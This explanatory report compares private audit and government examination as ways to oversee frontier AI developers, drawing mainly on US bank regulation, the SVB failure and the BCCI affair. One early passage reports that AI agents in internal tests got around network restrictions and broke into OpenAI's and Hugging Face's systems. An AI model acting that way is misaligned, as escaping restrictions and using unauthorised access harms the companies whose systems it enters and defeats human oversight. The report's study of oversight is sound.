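# Combining External Audit and Government Examination to Oversee Frontier AI Developers

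## What auditors and government examiners do

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Most have published a safety framework, a document in which the developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. Outsiders can check in two main ways whether a company does what it has published. In an external audit, a private body outside the company checks its claims or controls and writes a conclusion, usually for the board or the owners. In an examination, government staff with legal powers to obtain non-public information inspect the company themselves.

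Large American banks have long had both external auditors and government examiners. The idea of treating AI companies similarly dates back to at least 2024, when *From Principles to Rules* proposed that regulators watch frontier developers closely, perhaps from permanent desks in the developers' offices, while independent third parties test the models for dangerous capabilities and audit the companies' governance. Researchers, legislators and the White House have since proposed their own versions.

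### The practices in question

Safety frameworks generally rely on thresholds. The developer assesses which severe harms its models might make possible, tests each new model for the relevant abilities before release, and adds protections if the model crosses a threshold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes models that have already crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own rules.

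Other practices concern the company more than the model. A developer has to monitor the models its staff use before outsiders have access. It has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It also needs a plan for incidents and a board that learns of risks early enough to act. Testing a model's behaviour reveals little about these practices, and Gomez and colleagues point out that filtering a model's answers does not prevent theft of its weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should therefore apply to the large developer and cover its activities as a whole, including matters such as sabotage by insiders.

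*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During the company's internal training and security tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July. A check limited to products on sale could easily have missed the incident.

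### The parts of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its newest model. The auditor must judge this claim against audit criteria, which might be the developer's safety framework, a statute or an industry security standard. The choice of criteria matters because a company with an undemanding framework can honestly pass an audit against it, and AI has few settled standards to use instead.

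The auditor then gathers evidence. Suppose the company relies on a rule that two people must approve every transfer of the weights. That rule is an internal control, a procedure inside a company meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. The auditor might read the approval logs, interview the engineers who hold the keys, and try to move a file with only one person's approval. The auditor then states in writing whether the claim holds and with how much assurance, meaning how confident the auditor is in it, given the evidence. An auditor who saw only documents the company chose can offer little assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company.

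Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Outsiders may therefore know that an audit took place but very little about what the auditor found. Even a full report can mislead readers who expect too much of it. In financial auditing, members of the public tend to take a clean report as a guarantee against fraud, which is more than auditors promise. AI developers also keep changing their systems, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

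People sometimes use "audit" loosely to include model evaluations, which test what one system does, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw or whether it deceives its users. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in these tests. An auditor can use the results as evidence, but the results don't show whether the company acted on what the test found. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. METR had gone further in one case by reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field, though at the lowest of their four levels.

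Internal audit is a company's permanent function for checking its own governance, risk management and controls. Its head reports to the board, which gives the auditors some independence from the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues trace the discipline to the 1930s and note that it is now standard at listed companies. Internal auditors can usually see more than outsiders can, and more often. Even if a company hires an outside firm to do the work, the function still belongs to the company and serves its board.

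Certification is narrower, in that a certifier confirms that an organisation meets a fixed standard. AI developers advertise security credentials of this kind, such as ISO and SOC 2. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

### What examiners can do that auditors cannot

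An auditor works under a contract with the company and an examiner works under a statute, which explains most of the differences between them. Examinations are part of a wider practice that Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* calls supervision, meaning continuing oversight by officials who have powers to get information and discretion to act on it. These officials can read internal documents, question employees at every level and sit in on meetings, without first suspecting an offence. They also choose what to look at. If an interview about weight security raises a concern about an unreleased model, the examiner can pursue it, where an auditor might have to renegotiate the scope with the client.

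Examiners commonly deliver their findings in private. This gives the company a chance to correct problems, and it has some reason to be candid because officials can be more lenient with a firm that cooperates. If the company does nothing, the officials escalate. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the sequence in banking as a ladder that runs from a question to a warning to an order, with the power to freeze a product or block a dividend near the top. Enforcement means the orders, fines, restrictions and court action that follow a breach. Wills would give AI supervisors comparable powers to delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. His scheme depends on legislation that bars companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

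*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how American lenders check their algorithms for discrimination, found that strong supervision and examination can lead firms to make routine corrections, although these fell well short of ending discrimination. The study also warns that a new administration can use regulatory discretion for different ends. Officials may also fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss supervisor FINMA voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, never took the strongest step open to it before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

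The US government body that tests frontier models has no powers of this kind. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. All five leading American developers had agreed to take part by then, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test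 AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

Developers take part by choice. The mandate on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* refers to voluntary agreements and standards, and lists no power to demand a document or stop a release. The center therefore evaluates models from inside government but does not examine companies in the sense used here.

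The US government also has a newer scheme, based on an executive order of June 2026, for classified tests of models' hacking ability, which is also voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider could catch a mistake. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September.

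### The case for two layers, and the case against

Owners and the public want different things from oversight. Shareholders want to know whether managers are putting the company's value at risk, and they may reasonably accept a gamble whose worst losses would fall on the public. An auditor who reports to the board can inform it fully about such a gamble without making the public any safer. The public needs someone who works for it and can object to the gamble.

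The auditor's lack of legal power is the more practical difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's systems on the same footing as employees (The Tribune, *Must slow the pace down*, 2026). This is much more than evaluators had before, but the company can presumably withdraw it. Developers can limit evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press). In October it was still undecided who would pay the evaluators and to whom they would report, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026). An auditor who depends on a company's staff for evidence also has no means of protecting them. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees at the time, two of whom believe the reason was how they had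 communicated with outside evaluators; the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Payment from the audited company makes this worse. Arthur Andersen signed off on the accounts of the energy company Enron while collecting millions from it, and neither firm survived the scandal. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who works in the developer's offices is still only an auditor without independent funding, a way to escalate concerns or the power to stop anything.

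Governments have, or could give themselves, the legal power to oversee AI developers, but they are short of people who can use it well. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or match the industry's pace, and Wills concedes that developers pay far better. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the Associated Press reported in November that the agency had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials in that position mostly read what the company sends them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that this sort of oversight can decline into formal compliance. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have private auditors do most of the work, under public bodies that set minimum requirements and punish negligent audits. They add that this avoids giving one institution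 all the power over AI oversight.

Using both auditors and government examiners can also duplicate work and increase the risk of theft. Two teams may ask the same engineers for the same logs, and each additional holder of a developer's secrets is another target. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants government-funded research centres to assess the classified tests, acknowledges that another assessor takes time and resources, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

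Auditors and examiners may each rely too much on the other. An examiner with forty things to inspect will be tempted to skip the one an auditor has just passed, and the auditor may take the examiner's silence as reassurance. Logan Koepke of the civil-rights group Upturn raised a similar concern with the Associated Press, asking what role government testing would play once companies hire their own evaluators. In aviation, the American regulator wrongly relied on Boeing to check its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Auditors and examiners could also be captured, meaning that they serve the firm they oversee instead of the public, because the auditor wants the contract renewed and the examiner may hope for a job in the industry.

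These objections tell most strongly against arrangements in which both layers work from the same material, chosen by the company. Two favourable opinions are then worth little more than one. If the examiners sometimes collect evidence for themselves, and can see how the auditors reached their conclusions, the second layer has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. Whether they do so depends on the details of each arrangement, and five questions bring those out:

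1. Who appoints the auditor, who pays, and who can end the engagement?
2. Who receives the auditor's report, and in what form: the board, the government, the public?
3. What can government staff see for themselves, and can they demand it or only ask?
4. What can the government do about a bad finding, from a private warning up to stopping a release?
5. Against what standard do auditors and officials judge safety, and who wrote it?

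## Banks in the United States: private audit and public examination together

If a bank has $300 billion in assets and its parent company trades on the New York Stock Exchange, an accounting firm audits its accounts once a year, and government examiners inspect its loans, cash and management more or less all the time. Both groups read many of the same documents, but the auditor checks whether the accounts give a fair picture of the bank's finances, while the examiner assesses whether the bank might fail.

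Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s. Banking law began requiring external audits in 1991, when Congress responded to a decade of bank and savings-and-loan failures by adding section 36 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Its title in the U.S. Code is "Early identification of needed improvements in financial management". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, sets the detailed requirements in a regulation known as Part 363.

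### The yearly audit

Under Part 363 (eCFR, *Annual Independent Audits and Reporting Requirements*), a committee of the bank's board appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. At a bank of this size, all committee members must be independent of management, and the statute keeps the bank's large customers off the committee. The bank pays for its own audit, but the executives who produced the figures should not control the contract.

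Management first prepares the accounts under generally accepted accounting principles and signs a report on the bank's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. For example, a second employee might have to compare the bonds in the bank's ledger with the records of the firm that holds them. The auditor then tests the accounts and the controls and gives an opinion on each. If the bank still has a material weakness (a flaw that could let a serious misstatement through) at the end of the year, the auditor cannot call the controls effective.

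These controls are only a small part of what keeps a bank safe. A bank could record every bond correctly and still own far too many, and its auditor could properly approve both the accounts and the controls.

The auditor addresses the opinions to the shareholders and the board. A listed bank must also file them with its main federal regulator, any state supervisor and the FDIC within 90 days of the end of its financial year, and the public can read them. The auditor's other letters to the bank go to the regulators too, but the FDIC keeps those confidential.

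Section 36 originally also required auditors to carry out procedures, agreed with the FDIC, to check whether the bank was complying with designated laws and regulations. Congress dropped that duty in 1996, in a law meant to reduce paperwork. Management must still state each year whether the bank complied with the designated safety and soundness laws, but Part 363 does not require the auditor to attest to that statement. Having private auditors certify that an AI developer follows safety rules would therefore apply to AI a kind of check that American banking law no longer requires.

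Smaller banks are exempt from these rules. Since January 2026, the audit requirement has applied from $1 billion in assets and the opinion on controls from $5 billion, up from $500 million and $1 billion. According to the FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, the change released nearly 800 banks. About 1,000 remain covered, with roughly 95% of the industry's assets. The second threshold dates from 2005, and inflation alone would not justify raising it fivefold. The FDIC also wanted the rules to cover about the same share of banks as in earlier years, and to spare small banks the cost. It will now adjust the thresholds regularly for consumer prices. One commenter warned that many such adjustments together loosen the controls on risk.

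### The examiners and their powers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve examines the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines the other state-chartered banks that it insures. A large bank usually deals with at least two of these agencies.

Each of the biggest banks has a team of government examiners who work on no other bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups, or 120 to 160 in all. The OCC tends to keep its examiners permanently in the banks' offices. A team plans its work a year at a time. It spends most of its time reviewing the bank's reports, some of which arrive daily, and it meets people at the bank, from directors to specialists on particular trades. It also chooses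 a few subjects for closer inspection. Examiners usually start with the bank's own process for managing a risk and check the underlying data if the bank's explanation seems inadequate.

Even 20 examiners cannot read everything a bank with tens of thousands of employees produces, so they depend on the bank to sort and summarise much of it. They may soon have less help, because in October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board told staff that it would shrink its supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

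Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall score. The rating is called CAMELS, after the initials of the six categories. If examiners want something fixed, they send the board a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. Ratings and findings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them.

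A bank that fails to fix the problem can expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix it. The agencies can then issue formal orders, impose fines and remove executives, and they announce most of these actions publicly. They can also refuse to let a badly rated bank expand or merge.

### Who checks the auditors

The banking agencies also have some power over auditors. An accountant who audits a bank under section 36 must agree to hand over working papers on request, and the agencies can bar an accountant from such work for good cause. However, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does the regular checks on accounting firms. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal discredited the profession's practice of policing itself. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial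 markets, approves its rules and budget. The NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a Commerce Department report on AI, lists the PCAOB's main duties as registering audit firms, setting auditing standards, inspecting the firms and disciplining them.

Most of the PCAOB's funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, which Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) puts at $306 million for 2026. Its inspectors therefore don't depend on fees that an audit firm could withhold.

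The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. They check whether the evidence in the auditor's files was enough to support the opinion. If it was not, the audit goes into Part I.A of a public report. The client's accounts may still be correct even then, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also criticise firms' quality controls, but those criticisms stay confidential if the firm deals with them within a year.

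Inspections began at about the same time for most large American firms, which makes it hard to test whether they improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, instead studied the auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. These auditors must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let its inspectors in. Compared with auditors the inspectors could not reach, those they could reach warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

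Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies for which the American inspections took effect at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once its auditor came under the new regime, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Both studies rely on indirect measures, and neither is specifically about banks. Lamoreaux's is more useful here because it compares broadly similar auditors, under the same American rules, who differed in whether a public inspector could open their files.

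The latest inspection results look very good for the four largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that had a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
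| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms much higher, at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Because inspectors look for risky audits, these figures are not estimates for audits in general.

George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's inspection results. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fall is far too large to be chance and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but said nothing about this one. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.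 Kramer suspects that the new board or the SEC removed findings after firms complained, though he admits that this is speculation about a secret process.

The firms' simpler explanation is that their audits improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, also reports real progress. Low rates have some precedent too, since the Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020 before it more than doubled, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Kramer's figures show a change, but outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the audits or the inspectors.

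In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the PCAOB, but the Senate took the provision out. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% in 2026, to $362.1 million, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut that still needs the SEC's approval. The SEC has also set up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that this group may replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer, although the SEC has not said so.

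Inspections will change as well. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, argues that inspectors learn too little about a firm from a small, non-statistical sample of its audits. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that he wants them to concentrate on the firm's system of quality control, while still reviewing a minimum number of individual audits. This could reveal weaknesses that affect hundreds of clients, but inspectors could also end up spending their time on descriptions of how a firm is supposed to work. Meanwhile, the PCAOB has relaxed its new standard for quality-control systems. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved the relaxed version on 2 November. It takes effect on 15 December 2026.

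### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had an auditor and a team of examiners, but it still failed in two days. It served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits helped it triple in size to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began withdrawing their deposits. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and on 10 March regulators closed the bank.

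KPMG had signed its audit opinion on 24 February, 14 days before the failure. It reached favourable conclusions on the 2022 accounts of the parent company, SVB Financial Group, and on the company's internal control over financial reporting at the end of that year. The one matter it named as especially demanding to audit was the allowance for loans that customers might not repay.

The accounts did disclose the fall in the value of the bonds. Accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold them until they mature and is able to do so. SVB recorded about $91 billion of bonds this way and disclosed that their market value was about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was almost as large as the company's entire equity, about $16 billion, so a careful reader could have worked out that SVB would be close to insolvent if it had to sell the bonds.

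KPMG's critics say it should not have accepted that SVB was able to keep the bonds, given how quickly depositors could withdraw their money. Auditors also have to warn readers if they have substantial doubt that a company can continue for another year, and KPMG gave no such warning. In August 2026 a federal judge found that investors had made a sufficient case to add a claim that KPMG ignored red flags (Varona, 2026, *KPMG Must Face Beefed Up Investor Suit Over SVB Failure*).

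KPMG argues that it followed professional standards and that an audit cannot take account of a bank run or of decisions managers make after the auditor signs. In November it agreed to pay the investors $224.5 million. It told reporters that it stood by its audits and had settled for business reasons, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Investors Settle With KPMG Over Silicon Valley Bank Collapse* (2026). A court will now probably never decide whether the audit was adequate.

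Unlike KPMG, the examiners were responsible for judging whether SVB could survive a rise in interest rates or a run on its deposits, and they had seen much of the trouble. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published in April 2023. In late 2021 examiners had sent SVB six findings about how it managed its cash. In May 2022 they criticised its board, its risk management and its internal audit.

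The examiners were slower to act on interest-rate risk. SVB had broken its own limits on and off since 2017, but they did not issue a finding about it until November 2022. By then the bank had changed the assumptions in its risk model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

Barr's review concludes that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. SVB kept satisfactory ratings for management until the summer of 2022. Supervisors then began work on a memorandum of understanding, the mildest step beyond a finding, but had not delivered it when the bank failed. Part of the delay came from SVB's growth. In 2021 its supervision passed from a small regional team to the unit for large banks, and the new team needed time to form its own view. Supervisors also told the reviewers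 that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

Barr blamed some of this on looser rules and supervision under his predecessor. Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor who has since taken his post, objected that the review was the work of a single board member. Their dispute affects how much weight to give the political explanation, but it casts little doubt on the sequence of findings and missed chances.

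SVB's managers later used the good ratings in their own defence. At a June 2026 trial over the FDIC's claims, the former chief financial officer conceded that the bank had taken "excessive risks" by its own definition for a sustained period. The next day he testified that regulators had consistently given it satisfactory ratings (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). In August the judge found that the parent company's reckless investment strategy had cost the bank more than $5 billion (Archer, 2026, *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim*).

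It is therefore hard to blame SVB's failure on a lack of access. The auditor answered a narrow question, possibly too generously, and the examiners answered the broader one late and did little about what they found. It is not clear that more documents would have helped either of them, but it might have helped if the bank had been restricted automatically whenever a finding stayed open past a deadline.

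### Where the comparison with AI developers breaks down

Bank auditors such as KPMG can follow established American accounting rules, including rules on how to value a bond. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes these rules, and the SEC recognises them as authoritative. Two competent auditors who look at the same loan should therefore reach similar answers, and if they don't, a court or the PCAOB can decide which of them misapplied the rule. The NTIA judges the financial system relatively effective and suggests that AI policy could borrow from it, for instance by creating an oversight board for AI auditors. But such a board would have little to enforce at first, because AI has few settled standards.

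Examiners also have measures with legal force, such as the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its assets, weighted by risk. If the ratio falls below set levels, the law requires regulators to step in and eventually to close the bank. AI has no measure of danger that officials could use in this way. Even in banking, capital ratios can be misleading. SVB's looked comfortable shortly before it failed, partly because the rules let a bank of its size leave unrealised losses on its bonds out of the calculation. Size is also a less reliable guide to potential harm for AI companies than for banks. A bank's assets give a fair idea of what its failure might cost the insurance fund, but even a small AI company might build or steal a dangerous model.

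Banking supervisors have also had many failures to learn from. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough, the law requires the supervising agency's inspector general to investigate why the bank failed and how well the agency had supervised it. Examiners can therefore compare a troubled bank with hundreds of earlier ones and know roughly which signs to worry about. Examiners at a frontier AI developer would have only a handful of incidents to learn from, none of them the kind of catastrophe they were meant to prevent.

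## What auditors and supervisors tell each other

A bank's auditor and its supervisor each learn things the other could use. The auditor may find false documents in the loan files, while the supervisor may know that regulators abroad distrust the bank's owners. British law sets out in some detail what the two may and must tell each other, largely because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991.

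### What the Bank of England learned about BCCI

BCCI's structure made it hard for outsiders to follow its business. Its two main banks were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but did little business in either place and operated in dozens of other countries. For years, two accounting firms each audited part of the group. Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit in 1987, the same year supervisors from eight countries formed a group to oversee BCCI jointly.

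In October 1989 a senior BCCI officer approached a Price Waterhouse partner and began hinting at false loans and hidden accounts. *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI* (Blackhurst, 1992) describes how the officer pointed the auditors to an affiliate in the Cayman Islands. BCCI's managers had told the auditors it was dormant, but it was active and losing a lot of money. Price Waterhouse then wrote BCCI a gloomy report that did not mention the informant. The Bank of England, which supervised BCCI in Britain, did not see the report.

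Early in 1990 a senior partner and a colleague went to see Roger Barnes, the Bank of England's head of banking supervision. They entered the building separately in case someone from BCCI saw them, and agreed with Barnes to keep no record. The official inquiry later found that they had probably mentioned the informant and some of the suspect deals. Barnes remembered only a complaint that the audit was going badly and that BCCI's chief executive, Swaleh Naqvi, was slow to provide information.

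The accountants came back on 2 March for a much longer meeting, and this time someone took notes. They brought up the informant again and questioned Naqvi's honesty. Barnes did not mention either visit to the Board of Banking Supervision, whose outside experts advised the Bank of England, because he thought it wrong to pass on mere suspicions.

On 18 April Price Waterhouse reported that BCCI needed at least $1.8 billion to survive. The government of Abu Dhabi provided money, and Price Waterhouse approved the 1989 accounts. In June the firm told the Bank of England that BCCI's systems and controls were satisfactory, an opinion it abandoned within months. From November the firm and the Abu Dhabi shareholders investigated the problem loans through a committee in which the Bank of England took no part.

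The Bank of England could have commissioned its own report under section 41 of the Banking Act 1987, but did so only in March 1991. It again chose Price Waterhouse. The chancellor told Parliament that the principle was to appoint whichever firm seemed best placed (Hansard, 1991). Price Waterhouse knew the files, but it would be reviewing loans in accounts it had approved. The draft arrived in June and described an enormous fraud, and regulators closed BCCI in July.

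### What the Bingham report recommended

Lord Justice Bingham, who led the inquiry, concluded in his October 1992 report that the fraud should not have surprised the Bank of England. According to the extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI*, Price Waterhouse should have described the fraud more plainly and fully as it came to light, and the main shareholders should have disclosed what they knew. The auditors thought the Bank of England was broadly informed. Bingham also found that the Bank of England had failed to follow up the warnings it received and had relied too heavily on the auditors for work that was its own responsibility.

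Price Waterhouse always said that BCCI had deceived it. Nearly 15 years later, the firm accepted a £150,000 fine from the accounting profession's disciplinary body. In Accountancy Age's *BCCI*, the firm's chairman stressed that the investigators had not found that it should have rejected the accounts.

Until then, only professional guidance had set out when a bank's auditor should go to the supervisor. Bingham recommended that Parliament make such reporting a legal duty, and the government accepted all his recommendations, according to Hansard (1992). Ministers also promised an explicit power to refuse or withdraw a licence if a bank's structure made it impossible to supervise. The Bank of England created a special investigations unit and expanded its on-site examinations. It also set up a legal unit, because Bingham thought it had exaggerated the legal conditions it had to meet before it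 could act. He wanted supervisors to concentrate on suspect banks rather than supervise every bank more intensively.

Lord Peston, speaking for the opposition, objected that the report blamed the auditors too much, and said the Treasury and the Bank of England had simply waited to be told. The dates partly support him. Price Waterhouse gave its first warnings without any legal duty to do so, and more than a year passed before the Bank commissioned its own report. A duty might have mattered more in earlier years, since the audits for 1987 and 1988 had already found imprudent lending. It might also have made the firm put its suspicions in writing in January instead of hinting at them in an unrecorded meeting.

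### The British rules since BCCI

Since 2013, two regulators have shared supervision of British finance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

An auditor must normally keep a client's information confidential. Section 342 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lifts that duty when the auditor speaks to a regulator in good faith and reasonably believes the information is relevant to the regulator's work. This covers opinions as well as facts, whether or not the regulator asked for them.

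The same section lets the Treasury require auditors to report to the regulator in certain circumstances, and the Treasury did so in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001*. An auditor must report a possible breach of the rules if the breach might matter to the regulator's decision whether to act. It must also report doubts about whether the firm still meets the conditions of its licence or can stay in business, and any inability to approve the accounts. The duty covers only what the auditor learns during the audit, so the auditor doesn't have to look further. An adviser at ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, points out that the duty continues after the audit contract ends, so a bank can't silence its auditor by dismissing it. A 2023 Act provides for the repeal of these regulations, but the repeal had not taken effect by February 2024.

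If an auditor reports a bank in this way, the bank's board must hear of it at the same time, unless there are compelling reasons not to tell it. Notice lets an honest board start fixing the problem at once. The exception matters because at BCCI, notice would have warned Naqvi, whom the auditors suspected.

Other contact is more routine. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) must by law share information with auditors and publish a code of practice on how it will do so. Its code, published in *The relationship between the external auditor and the supervisor* (2013), was still among its guidance in March 2026. Under the code, supervisors meet the auditors of larger firms privately at least once a year. For the most important British firms, they also hold a yearly meeting with the chair of the firm's audit committee and at least two more with the auditors, one during audit planning and one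 before the audit ends. The participants discuss where managers might be biased, which controls are weak and whether the firm can survive. Under the code, auditors also should not rely on the firm to pass on relevant information.

Auditors of the largest banks also answer written questions from the PRA each year. They send the answers privately at the end of the audit, and the PRA received the first ones in April 2017, according to Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews Written Auditor Reporting policy* (2023). PRA officials choose the questions, so the PRA gets more than a copy of the audit opinion.

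If officials want a closer examination, section 166 of the Act lets them require a review by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The FCA explains that the regulator sets the scope, the firm under review pays, and either may appoint the reviewer. The firm under review must also help the reviewer.

Regulators use this power sparingly. The FCA commissioned 11 reviews in the last three months of 2025 (FCA, *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3*) and only four in the next three. The PRA commissioned nine in the quarter ending in November 2025 and left the firms to sign all nine contracts (Bank of England, 2026). Three insurance reviews completed in 2025/26 cost about £625,000 in total (FCA, *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26*, 2026). That is a small sum for a large insurer and would be trivial for a frontier developer.

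Reviewers hired by the firm still have some reason to please it, but the regulator writes the questions, so the reviewers cannot narrow them to suit the firm. This makes the arrangement more independent than an ordinary audit, even though the firm pays in both cases.

### Four channels compared

Together, the British and American rules provide four ways for an auditor's knowledge to reach the government. Suppose an auditor discovers in February that a frontier developer's managers have hidden from the board that model weights were stolen.

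If the company only has to forward the finished report, officials might read it months later and find one sentence about weak access controls. The auditor will probably have discussed the wording with managers, who would prefer it mild. Employees may talk to the auditor fairly freely because they expect only the conclusions to leave the company, but the government learns little. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from many countries, recommends in *External audit* (2026) that auditors report serious matters through the bank only where the law does not let them report directly.

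Officials who can read the auditor's working papers would see much more, including interview notes, access logs and the questions the auditor chose not to pursue. In some countries they can also see how a senior reviewer from the audit firm challenged the team's conclusions. Access to these papers is therefore the best channel for catching a careless or compliant auditor. It is seldom quick, because officials usually ask for the papers after the audit and must know what to look for. Auditors who expect the government to read their notes may also write fewer of them, and the staff they interview may be more careful about what they say. Professional rules on documentation do more to prevent missing notes than guarded interviews.

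Requiring the auditor to report directly to the government is the fastest option. The government could learn of the theft within days, though the report might have little evidence behind it. Managers with something to hide will tell the auditor less under this rule, but they were unlikely to be candid about a theft they were concealing anyway. The larger weakness is that the auditor decides when the duty applies, and an auditor who wants to keep the client can nearly always find a reason to wait for more evidence.

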